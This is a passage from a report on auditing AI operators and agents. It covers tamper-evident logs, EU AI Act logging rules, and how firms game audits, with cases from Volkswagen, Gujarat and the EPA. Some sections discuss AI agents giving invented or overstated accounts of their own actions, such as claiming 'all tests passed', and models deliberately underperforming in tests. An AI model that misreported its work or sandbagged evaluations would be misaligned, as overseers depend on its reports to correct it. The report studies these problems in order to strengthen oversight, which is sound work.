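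The simplest defence is for auditors to compare the latest hashes they received. If the auditors don't know of each other, the operator can publish its roots where everyone will see the same ones, such as in a public log, a time-stamping service or a blockchain. A log the operator controls isn't enough because, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, outsiders would still have to trust the operator.

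Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated that anchoring 100,000 events to a blockchain in batches of 100 would cost about $6,885 on Ethereum's main network and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. At one event per second, the operator could rewrite at most the last 100 seconds before the next anchor. Batches of ten would cut that to ten seconds and raise the cost on the cheaper network to about $23. Someone also has to watch for late anchors, because an operator that delays them has longer to rewrite the log. Publishing the root doesn't oblige the operator to hand over the entries, and if the operator loses them, the root proves only that a log once existed.

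### Lawful deletion

Privacy law may require an operator to delete personal data, and old files may be deleted under ordinary storage rules before anyone investigates. A hash chain shows that records were deleted but can't restore their contents.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a way to delete data without breaking the chain. The system encrypts sensitive contents and puts only their hashes in the chain. After the retention period, it erases the encrypted contents, keeps the entry and records the erasure. An auditor can still verify that the agent requested something at 10:00:05 and that the system allowed it, but perhaps not which client order it read. Other designs destroy the encryption key instead. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that whether this satisfies EU privacy law depends partly on whether the remaining details can identify a person.

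A retention duty keeps the contents available for longer, but it requires more storage and leaves more personal data that thieves could steal. An agent that acts once a second would produce about 8 gigabytes in six months at 512 bytes per event, the size Bindschaedler and colleagues used in their tests. Long documents and conversations would take far more space. Alternatively, an outside party could hold an encrypted copy until the limitation period for claims ends.

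An auditor should not treat a lost log as proof of a violation. In Zhao's email case, a storage migration destroyed an hour of approval records. Zhao would call the claim about that hour's email undecidable and report the lost log separately as a record-keeping failure.

Surviving text can sometimes supply part of what the logs leave out. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signature in each agent's words, so an auditor can later tell which agent wrote each passage. With four to six agents, it assigned 82% to 87% of the text units correctly. When the researchers removed all agent names, agent-level attribution was only 22% to 24%, compared with at most 4% for other methods. Knowing which agent wrote a passage doesn't establish what that agent did or whether anyone approved the action.

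### A model's account of its own actions

An auditor could ask the brokerage's agent why it bought the shares, and it might answer that prices were rising. The model would generate that answer from its instructions and the other text in its context, without needing to consult the log. The answer could be accurate, mistaken or invented, and the relevant part of the conversation may no longer be in the context.

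The same caution applies to what a model writes while it works. If it writes that "all tests passed", the log should record that statement as an output and the test result as a separate event. Dai and colleagues classify an agent's words as "narration" and do not count them as corroboration of what happened. Three models that read the records overstated the share of their evidence that rested on something other than the agent's own words, by 18, 55 and 46 percentage points. They still named the fault in a run correctly in 74% to 91% of cases, so a reader can reach the right answer without knowing how well the evidence supports it.

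Bindschaedler and colleagues leave a model's written reasoning out of their log. They argue that it varies between models, that it raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and that contracts may forbid logging it. But if the log included the agent's reasoning and it mentioned client orders, an investigator would know where to look, though they would still have to check it against the record of reads.

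### What logging costs

Recent measurements suggest that speed is rarely a good reason to refuse tamper-evident logging. *AuditWeave* (2026) found that hash-chained recording was 93 times slower than adding items to a plain list but still handled about 44,600 events a second on one processor core. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, which intercepts each action, checks it against rules and signs the record before the action runs. These steps add a few milliseconds, whereas a model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond.

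| Source | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, against 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log |
| *AuditWeave* | About 22 microseconds per event |
| Nian and colleagues | Median of 8.3 milliseconds per action, including the rule check |
| Dai and colleagues | Outside ledger 1.08 times the size of the harness's records at minimum, 2.78 times as stored |

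The figures come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Most of the workload in *Agent Flight Recorder* was synthetic, and the tasks in *Hearsay* lasted at most seven minutes. None of the measurements includes the lawyers, outside custodians and staff that a company would need to run such a log and answer questions about it.

Few developers have adopted even the logging measures that are easy to implement. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record outsiders can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three keep an append-only log, which allows additions but not changes, but outsiders must still trust the software that writes it. A structured log, which can be searched by field, would also help an operator's own staff. In a simulated attack, Bindschaedler and colleagues searched a plain log for the relevant safety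 check and got 79 matches, of which one was correct. A search by field returned only the correct match, but the researchers had planted the failure and written the queries themselves.

### The EU's logging duties

The EU's AI Act requires logging for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for certain sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and AI in certain products already covered by EU safety laws listed in Annex I. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial changes to the system, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring in use. A provider develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name, and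 a deployer uses it. Either can be an operator in the sense used here.

The Act lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must record at least when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, operators have considerable freedom to decide which events are relevant.

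Article 19, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs*, requires providers to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers. Both duties apply only to logs the company controls, and other laws, particularly on data protection, may change the period. A provider whose customers hold all the logs may have nothing to keep. An operator that always deletes logs at six months may have none left when an injured person complains in the seventh, although the auditor could ask whether six months suited the system's purpose.

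These duties do not yet apply. The European Union changed the timetable in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026. The duties for the uses in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026 and will now start on 2 December 2027, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The duties for the products in Annex I will start on 2 August 2028, according to *Agentic process evidence* (2026). Both dates cover Articles 12, 19 and 26.

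*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that the Act requires results such as traceability but does not prescribe how to build the log. Article 12 doesn't mention hash chains, outside anchors or independent copies. An operator might satisfy part of the duty with a log that lacks the information needed to answer the auditor's question. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) raises this possibility about human oversight. Technical standards may fill in some of the detail. Zhao reports that in September 2026 an international standard on AI logging was at the final-draft stage and a European one was awaiting approval.

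These duties would probably not apply to the brokerage's agent, because Annex III does not list trading on a firm's own account. The regulator would have to rely on financial law to get the log, or test the agent itself.

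## Testing a system from outside when its operator can prepare for the test

If the regulator tests the brokerage's agent, the firm will know about the test and can choose which copy and settings to supply. Car regulators had a similar problem with Volkswagen, whose diesel cars passed laboratory emissions tests while polluting far more on the road.

### Volkswagen in the laboratory and on the road

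A carmaker needs a certificate from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it can sell a model in the United States. The official emissions test takes place in a laboratory, where the car runs on rollers at set speeds. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit organisation, commissioned West Virginia University to measure what diesel cars emit in ordinary driving. The award was about $69,000, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

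For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted portable instruments to three cars and drove them on five Californian routes covering highways, cities and hills. Two of the cars also took the official test at the laboratory of the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air regulator. The table compares their emissions of nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases, with the US limit.

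| Car | Laboratory | Road |
|---|---|---|
| First Volkswagen | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Second Volkswagen | Less than half the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| Car from another maker | Not tested | Within the limit, except about 10 times the limit on a hilly route |

The researchers could rule out some innocent explanations. They scanned the cars for faults and found none. The laboratory test includes a cold start, when emissions are usually higher, but the road tests started with warm engines, so the road results should have been lower. But hills did raise emissions, and the second Volkswagen met the limit on some flat stretches of highway. Thompson and colleagues warned that their conclusions applied only to the three cars they tested.

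Volkswagen told the regulators that technical issues and unexpected driving conditions could explain the results. In December 2014 it began a recall of about 500,000 US cars, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Volkswagen's Emissions Cheating Allegations* (2015). CARB began testing the fix in May 2015 and found little improvement. In August, the EPA and CARB refused to certify the 2016 models until the company explained the emissions. On 3 September, Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software that made the cars behave differently during tests.

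Volkswagen's admission came almost 16 months after the university's report, which is dated May 2014. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* describes more than 18 months of misleading answers to regulators, but it dates the study to March 2014.

The road test showed how much the cars polluted in normal use, but not why. It was useful because it left regulators with two conflicting measurements of the same cars, neither of which Volkswagen controlled. They could also check Volkswagen's claim that a technical fault was to blame, because a recall that fixed the fault should have closed the gap. Even then, Volkswagen confessed only after the regulators threatened its sales. Carmakers already had to list and justify every device that altered a car's emissions controls, but this had not exposed the software because the regulators relied on Volkswagen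 to make the list.

Regulators then made their own tests harder to prepare for. The EPA told Congress that it had made its procedures unpredictable to carmakers, according to the Daily Herald's *The Latest*. In a letter to Volkswagen that November, CARB (2015) reported that unusual driving patterns had revealed the same behaviour in two more models, an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg. A later settlement required Volkswagen to road-test its cars with the type of portable equipment that had exposed the company.

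### When the operator knows the questions

Online services can also adjust to an inspection. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, recount a 2025 Reuters report about Meta, the owner of Facebook. Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public library of advertisements for scams. Meta monitored their search terms, repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scam advertisements it found. When those searches returned fewer scams, the regulators could not conclude that users were seeing fewer.

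The same paper calculates how few answers an operator may need to falsify to pass an audit. Suppose a rule allows a lender's approval rates for men and women to differ by five percentage points, and an auditor tests the lender's model on 200 men and 200 women. If the true difference is six points, the lender could pass by changing two of the 400 answers. If the difference is 15 points, it would have to change at least 20.

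The auditor can include some applicants whose real outcomes it has already learned from another source. If the lender changes m of n answers, and k of the applicants are checks of this kind, the chance of catching it is

1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

Here q is the chance that the lender fails to recognise a check. With 20 checks that the lender cannot recognise (q = 1), the auditor has about a 10% chance of catching at least one changed answer if the lender has changed two, and a 64% chance if it has changed 20. If the lender can recognise half the checks (q = 0.5), the 64% chance falls to 40%. A clean result is therefore stronger evidence against many changed answers than against a few.

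Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues propose requiring the lender to give answers for a much larger group of applicants and commit to those answers. A cryptographic method then lets the auditor retrieve some of them without revealing which applicants it chose. The lender has to falsify many more answers to be confident of passing, which makes the deception easier to detect. The auditor still needs some true outcomes from another source.

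An operator might instead answer honestly and change its model after the audit. Yan and Zhang analysed this problem in 2022. They assumed that the new model must give the same answers to the audited questions, since the auditor could ask them again. If the auditor knows that the operator uses a simple type of model, those answers also limit how the new model can answer other questions. Yan and Zhang found that this knowledge can reduce the number of questions an auditor needs, but tested their method only on simple models and small datasets.

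In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024), Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues prove that if a model is flexible enough to fit any pattern of answers, no way of choosing the questions works better than picking them at random. If 10,000 people apply for loans and the auditor checks 500, the lender's next model must treat those 500 as before but could treat the other 9,500 in any way.

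The random sample gives a good estimate of how the model behaved during the audit, provided the answers were honest, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the model that later replaces it. The paper concludes that regulators need more than black-box access. An auditor with only black-box access could at least keep asking new questions after the official audit ends.

### Explanations as evidence

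The auditor could also ask the operator to explain its decisions. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare a remote AI service to a nightclub bouncer who gives a false reason for turning someone away. They prove that an auditor cannot rule out such a lie from a single explanation. Several explanations may be more informative. If a lender says it refused one applicant because of low income but approves a poorer one who is otherwise identical, the stated reason cannot be the whole truth.

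Some explanations describe a whole model, rather than one decision, with simple rules that reproduce most of its answers. Fairwashing means choosing such an explanation to make an unfair model look fair. The 2019 paper *Fairwashing* showed on real-world data that this is feasible.

Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that a misleading explanation can also fit decisions it was not built to explain, so an auditor who checks it against new cases may find nothing wrong. They suggest calculating how fair or unfair the model could appear under different explanations that all closely match its decisions. If the range is wide, any one of them is weak evidence of whether the model is fair.

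An auditor can still test an explanation. If the brokerage says its agent bought because prices were rising, the auditor can check whether the agent also bought at other times when prices rose as much.

### Comparing the test with real use

The closest equivalent of Volkswagen's road test is to compare a system's answers in an audit with what it did for ordinary users. An auditor can collect real outcomes from customers or use the public version of the service without announcing the audit. Data from the operator is a weaker basis for comparison. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues cite studies, including one from 2025, in which the data platforms gave researchers did not match what users saw. In a study of political polarisation on Facebook in 2020, the algorithm changed without notice.

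At the brokerage, the auditor could compare the test copy's trades with the exchange's records of the real agent's trades. The auditor could feed the test copy the public prices from the whole fortnight and count how often it bought just before a large client order. Suppose it did so three to nine times in each of 20 runs, but the real agent did so 40 times. The test copy would then probably differ from the real agent in its model, its settings or the information it received.

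The auditor picked out the forty purchases because they looked suspicious, and even an exact copy of the agent might not repeat all of them, so the auditor should replay the whole fortnight. Running the test 20 times shows how much the result varies by chance. The auditor would still need the log, because a large gap between the copy's results and the real agent's could also mean that the real agent had used a lawful source of data that the test left out, such as a news feed.

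This comparison is harder for a system that only the operator's staff use, because no outsider has a record of its behaviour. The auditor then needs access to the company itself.

### What deeper access adds

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four main kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor receives | What it adds |
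|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for the auditor's own inputs | Test scores and any failures the auditor manages to trigger |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of different outputs | Clues that guide the search for failures |
| White-box | The model's weights, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour, along with its internal activity and the ability to retrain it | Stronger attacks, evidence of internal causes, and abilities that appear only after further training |
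| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents, deployment details and internal test results | The origin of a problem and ideas for better tests |

An auditor with black-box access can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs and cannot test a model separately from the filters around it. An operator that knows the test cases can correct the system's behaviour on those cases without fixing the underlying fault.

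Auditors need the documents as well as white-box access to the model, because each can reveal things the other doesn't. An auditor could study every weight in the brokerage agent's model and still miss the changed permission, which a record of the deployment settings would show.

Even an auditor who has the training code and data can miss some kinds of manipulation. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) distinguishes a developer that edits a model by hand after training from one that trains many models and picks the one that suits it. Queries would not reveal the edit, but the training code and data together would. The code and data would not reveal the selective choice, because the chosen model really was produced from them. Selection would be harder to hide if the developer had to register its method of choosing in advance.

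*Adversarial Multiplicity* assumes that severe penalties will deter developers from fabricating documents outright. The Volkswagen case is a reason to doubt this, because the company agreed to plead guilty to charges that included making false statements and destroying documents.

### Objections about secrecy and security

While lobbying the European Union over its AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The Volkswagen case partly supports it, because the university found the problem without seeing any code, but the regulators then needed more than a year to learn the cause.

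Security is a stronger objection. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors who work for several AI companies could pass one company's information to another.

Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any analysis they like on a model without being able to copy its weights. They also recommend secure research facilities and legal penalties for leaks. Brundage and colleagues suggest having auditors work on monitored computers or at the company's offices, and dividing sensitive material between teams. They also want the testing environment to stop the company from watching the tests, because a company that saw them could prepare for the next audit.

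OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tried such an arrangement with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, using hardware designed to keep each side's information from the other. As of January 2026, the trials had covered only small systems that were not in commercial use. The security objection therefore justifies strict controls, but nobody had shown by then that this technology works for the largest models.

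### AI Assurance Levels

The four levels of assurance that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026, which they call AI Assurance Levels, combine these kinds of access. Each level also requires the auditor to take something on trust:

| Level | What it could establish | What it takes on trust | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tested system has no glaring failures under standard tests | Most of the company's statements | $300,000 to $600,000 |
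| 2 | Staff followed company policy in the areas examined, and the company did not pick only its favourable test results | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| 3 | The company has no major undisclosed training runs and is not concealing significant safety gaps | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
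| 4 | The company has no hidden systems, and not even small secret training runs | That nobody has found a completely new way around the checks | Several million dollars a year |

Level 1 has the same weakness as Volkswagen's laboratory test. At level 2, auditors would use statistical patterns in a model's outputs to check that the model they test is the one the company has deployed. This check would catch a substituted model but perhaps not a changed permission. They would also look for signs that a model deliberately performs worse in tests than it could.

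A correct result can also go out of date. A company might give its system a new tool or relax a filter days after an audit, so Brundage and colleagues propose that a finding lapse when the conditions it was based on change. Slow-moving matters, such as how managers make safety decisions, could be reviewed once or twice a year, while automated monitoring would track changes to the system continuously.

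Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 for all developers of the most advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, if companies and governments invested heavily. Their cost estimates are rough, and their claims about what levels 3 and 4 could establish are predictions.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

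Access matters less if the auditor has a reason not to use it. An operator that hires its own auditor can choose a lenient one, narrow the questions or refuse to publish the result. An auditor that hopes for more work from the operator may soften its findings without being asked. Brundage and colleagues report that AI developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information, as OpenAI could in the inquiry into the Hugging Face breach.

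Hired auditors can specialise, and a company may show a trusted contractor things that it would fight to keep from a regulator. To limit conflicts of interest at level 2, Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to draw income from several clients and to wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. From level 3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay the auditors.

A regulator that the operator cannot refuse doesn't necessarily notice more than an outsider does. The EPA had been certifying Volkswagen diesels that contained the hidden software since the 2009 models. The university could find the discrepancy because the cars were on public roads, where Volkswagen did not control the test. It had no power to demand an explanation, but the EPA and CARB could then use their control over certificates to get one.

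AI companies are harder to test in this way because they can close a researcher's account, and outsiders cannot test systems used only internally. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for researchers who test AI systems in good faith. That would help with public products, but only an auditor with a right of entry could examine the internal ones.

Such an auditor could still be lenient if the operator chose it and paid its fees. Researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat ran an experiment with the auditors of polluting factories to measure how much this matters.

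## Experiments with pollution auditors and self-reporting factories

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the plant's air and water pollution and sent the results to the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify anyone who filed false reports.

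Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. The low prices suggested that many auditors weren't doing the work. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audit reports were unreliable.

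### The Gujarat reform

Working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and chose about half of them at random for a new system. It covered the audits for 2009 and 2010 and changed four things:

- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, and nothing from the plant.
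- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements at the same places, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system, without having told the auditors that this might happen. The table shows how many readings for airborne particles were just below the legal limit, at 75% to 100% of it.

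| System | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Back-check readings just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 19% |
| New | 39% | 14% |

The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, but the back-checks found no such cluster, so plants were not cleaning up just enough to comply. Under the old system, auditors reported 7% of plants above the particle limit, while the back-checks found 59% above it, so the auditors must have invented many of their readings.

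Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limits was 29 percentage points higher in auditors' reports under the old system than in the back-checks. The reform cut that gap by about 80%, to roughly five points. Pollution varies from day to day, so an honest audit and a back-check ten days later will often disagree, but chance variation would produce differences in both directions.

The higher fee might have drawn better auditors to the new system. To test this, Duflo and colleagues looked at audit firms that worked under both systems at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit under the new system than under the old one. When the researchers also subtracted the back-check readings, to allow for real differences in pollution, the estimate was in the same direction but too imprecise to be conclusive.

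### Cleaner plants, up to a point

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower in the reformed group. Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower. For one common measure of organic waste in water, a difference of that size would be about 60 milligrams per litre, twice the legal limit. The effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group enlarged the overall difference, and limiting the most extreme readings reduced it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

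The share of readings within the limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Plants slightly over the limit probably cut less because they had little to fear from an honest audit. The regulator threatened closure or disconnected utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

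Since every reformed plant received the whole package, the experiment can't show which part worked. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also argue that the parts depend on one another, because an auditor who faced no back-checks could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings, and auditors could still win business through a reputation for leniency if they weren't randomly assigned. An AI regulator that only moved auditors' pay to a neutral fund, as Brundage and colleagues would require from level 3, would be copying just one of the reform's four parts.

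Back-checks are also harder for AI. A second team can repeat an auditor's tests on a saved copy of a model, but it can check the model's past behavior only by rereading the firm's log. If the log is wrong, the second team may repeat the auditor's mistake.

Gujarat also had several dozen audit firms and hundreds of fairly similar plants, whereas few companies build the most advanced AI systems and an auditor needs a long time to learn each one. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in markets of that kind, but warn that back-checkers might start colluding with auditors over more than two years.

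### Self-audits and inspections in Norway

A Norwegian experiment compared firms' own reports with inspections. In 2007 the country's environmental regulator began to enforce rules on hazardous substances in goods such as toys, electronics and construction products. It had barely enforced these rules before. About 2,000 firms imported such goods from Asia. The regulator grouped them by type, size and potential harm, then randomly assigned the firms in each group to audit themselves, be inspected or be left alone.

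In *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, Telle (2012) analysed 420 self-audits and 114 inspections from the first three rounds of the experiment, which he had helped to set up. For self-audits, firms filled in a form and posted it. For inspections, an official filled in the same form during a visit. The regulator tried to keep the people judging the forms from knowing which type of audit each came from, but its small staff made this hard to guarantee.

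The regulator found at least one violation in 54% of the inspections but only 30% of the self-audits. Because inspections were assigned at random, violations should have been about equally common in both groups. If the inspectors caught every firm in violation, and no firm admitted to a violation it hadn't committed, the self-audits missed about 44% of the violators. If the inspectors missed some violators, the self-audits missed a larger share.

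These figures measure what the self-audits failed to reveal, but they don't show how many firms lied. Some firms may have misunderstood the rules, and the two kinds of audit may have picked up different violations. The regulator didn't record how serious each violation was, so the experiment can't show whether firms admitted minor violations and hid serious ones. The later journal article by Telle (2013) also concludes that firms under-reported.

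Both kinds of audit improved firms' later behaviour. The regulator found violations at 26% of firms that it had audited the year before, against 41% of the others. Inspections reduced later violations by 28 percentage points and self-audits by 12, so even unreliable self-reports seem to have helped. The overall effect hardly changed when Telle controlled for the type of the second audit, which suggests that firms had not just learned to fill in the form more flatteringly.

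By contrast, a letter telling firms to expect more audits had no detectable effect. Telle attributes this to the regulator's usual practice of warning firms first and punishing only those that ignored the warning. A firm that expects a second chance has little reason to comply before it gets caught, and may prefer not to learn the rules. In the reporting inequality, the letter raised p but left the penalty close to zero.

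This design could work well for firms that use AI agents, because there are many such firms. A regulator could send inspectors to one random group of firms and send the same questions to another. The difference between the two groups' results would give a minimum estimate of under-reporting. There are too few developers of the most advanced models for such a comparison. Inspectors would also be less sure of the truth than they were in Norway. A laboratory can test a toy without relying on the importer's form, but inspectors at the brokerage would still depend on the firm's log.

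### Air that regulators check one day in six

In the United States, the EPA decides whether each county meets national limits on particles in the air. In counties that fail, factories face stricter permits and the government can withhold highway funds. Many monitoring sites run only one day in six, because daily monitoring costs about $41,000 a year per site, compared with about $21,000 for the one-in-six schedule. The EPA publishes the monitoring dates before the year begins.

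Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite measurements from 2001 to 2013 to compare pollution on monitored days with pollution on the other five days of each six-day cycle. Particle pollution near 1,193 monitoring sites was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, which is about the difference between weekdays and weekends.

Ordinary causes are unlikely to explain the gap, since neither the weather nor the working week follows a six-day cycle. Zou found no gap around sites that measured every day. When a site closed, its gap disappeared because pollution rose on the days it would have been monitoring. Someone had apparently been holding pollution down on those days rather than moving it to other days.

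The gap varied with recent air quality. It exceeded 7% when the county's particle level in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and was close to zero when recent air had been clean. It was largest where a violation was most likely, so an auditor who looked only at the average might wrongly conclude that the problem was trivial.

The satellite data could not show who was responsible. Local governments probably played some part, because on monitored days they were 10% more likely to issue air-quality warnings, which urge people to drive less and save energy. Zou estimates that the monitoring schedule influenced about 100 of 6,232 warnings. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood-product manufacturers, which often run below capacity and can more easily shift production to another day.

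More frequent monitoring seems to help. Around sites that measured every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and could have been due to chance. Yet the EPA Office of Inspector General (2025) says intermittent sites typically operate every three, six or 12 days.

Local governments might also skip a measurement altogether. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) developed a test for whether monitors shut down when officials expect bad air. The EPA's Acid Rain Program discourages missing data at power plants by filling the gap with the highest recent value if too much is missing, as Zou explains in an interview in Resources. A regulator could similarly presume the worst plausible conduct during gaps in an AI operator's log unless the operator can show otherwise. This rule would need an exception for honest failures, such as the storage migration in Zhao's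 email case.

Zou's method needs an outside record that covers days when the regulator is watching and days when it isn't. For the brokerage, the regulator could use the exchange's list of trades to check whether the agent bought ahead of clients less often during announced inspections. A system that only its developer's staff use leaves no such record.

### What firms disclosed to the EPA

The EPA's 1995 audit policy, though not an experiment, left a record of which violations firms chose to disclose in return for lower fines. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico compared disclosed cases from 1994 to 1999 with violations that the EPA had found through ordinary enforcement. The typical disclosed violation was relatively minor, and more likely to concern missing reports than emissions. According to a later article, *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing*, reporting and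 record-keeping failures made up over 90% of the disclosures.

In 2008 the EPA itself acknowledged that many of the reported violations had been minor paperwork problems, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists. A few thousand companies had come forward by then, and some cases were serious enough to end in multimillion-dollar fines.

A paperwork violation isn't always harmless, since a missing emissions report can hide a leak. But the pattern doesn't prove that firms were hiding serious violations, because the policy excluded those that might cause serious harm, and minor violations may be more common. In *A dissolving paradox*, Nyborg and Telle (2004) found that minor violations in Norway were common where enforcement was lax, while serious ones were rarer.

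Comparing disclosures with the EPA's own cases helps only partly, because inspectors tend to look for serious violations. The study therefore shows how the violations firms disclosed differ from those the agency found, but not what share of violations were neither disclosed nor found. Even this comparison is difficult for AI, because no regulator has a comparable record of incidents it found itself.

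Leniency alone may not persuade many firms to report their own violations. Short and Toffel found that regulators had to devote substantial resources to enforcement before firms would take part in self-policing.

### Why some firms report minor incidents and others major ones

The EPA's record seems to contradict the common claim that firms report only major incidents, because they can't hide them, and keep quiet about the rest. Both patterns follow from the reporting inequality, depending on what a report costs and whether outsiders would find out anyway:

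| Incident | Outsiders would probably find out | Outsiders probably would not |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to report | Report | Report if there is some reward, such as a waived fine |
| Costly to report | Report if silence would cost more | Conceal |

Firms are likely to report mostly major incidents when these are hard to hide, as with an explosion or an attack on another company, and when reporting minor ones brings no reward. They are likely to report mostly minor incidents when a regulator is lenient about small violations and serious ones leave little trace outside the firm. One firm can do both, reporting its visible disasters and its small violations but not the serious incidents that only its own records reveal.

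Reporting rules also affect which incidents are reported. If a law requires reports only above a high threshold of harm, the official count will contain mostly major incidents, even if operators are honest. A leniency policy that excludes serious harm will draw mostly reports of minor incidents.

An AI developer that publishes a long list of small failures may therefore be unusually open, or may have left out the large ones. An outsider needs a second record of the same incidents to tell which. Researchers have sometimes found such records in medicine, workplaces, finance and aviation.

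## How many incidents go unreported in medicine, workplaces, finance and aviation

Researchers can calculate an under-reporting rate by comparing incident reports with a second record, such as patients' files or insurance claims. If a hospital's files show 50 patient injuries and its staff reported 10 of them, the rate is 80%.

This comparison assumes that the second record is complete, which it rarely is. When both records have gaps, a method called capture-recapture can estimate how many incidents are on neither. Biologists use it to count animals. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see how many of the next catch carry marks. For incidents, n1 is the number on the first list, n2 the number on the second and m the number on both. The estimated total is

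N = n1 × n2 / m

Suppose AI operators have reported 60 incidents to a regulator, researchers have learned of 50 incidents from people who were harmed, and 10 incidents are on both lists. The regulator's list contains 10 of the researchers' 50, or 20%. If it also contains 20% of all incidents, there were 300 incidents in total. The two lists together contain 100 different incidents (60 + 50 − 10), so the other 200 would be on neither.

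The result is sensitive to m. If vague descriptions lead the researchers to recognise only five of the ten matches, the estimate doubles to 600.

### When the same incidents reach both lists

The formula assumes that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the other list. This is often false for major incidents, because everyone notices them.

Suppose there were really 420 incidents, 20 major and 400 minor. Each list includes all 20 major incidents and 40 of the minor ones, and four of the minor ones are on both lists. Each list then has 60 incidents and they share 24, so the formula gives 60 × 60 / 24, or 150. The major incidents increase the overlap, which makes the lists look far more complete than they are.

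In this example, applying the formula to each group separately gives the correct totals of 20 major incidents and 400 minor ones. In practice, this works only if researchers know which characteristics affect reporting and both lists record them.

Copying between lists causes the same error. If every entry in a news-based collection of AI incidents came from an operator's own announcement, all of them would also be on the operator's list, and the formula would give an estimate of zero unreported incidents. The estimate would instead be too high if people who complain to a regulator were less likely to tell anyone else, because fewer incidents would appear on both lists.

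Capture-recapture also can't count incidents that had no chance of appearing on one of the lists. For instance, a list of clients' complaints would never include the brokerage's forty purchases.

### Injuries at work

The Bureau of Labor Statistics produces the official US count of work injuries from a yearly survey of employers. *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness is Missed By the Current National Surveillance System?* (Rosenman, Kalush and colleagues, 2006) compared the Michigan survey for 1999 to 2001 with claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays employees who get hurt or fall ill at work. It matched individual people by details such as name, age, employer and date of injury, and counted only cases with more than seven days off work. The table shows yearly averages.

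| | In the compensation claims | Not in the claims |
|---|---|---|
| In the survey | 13,685 | 17,115 |
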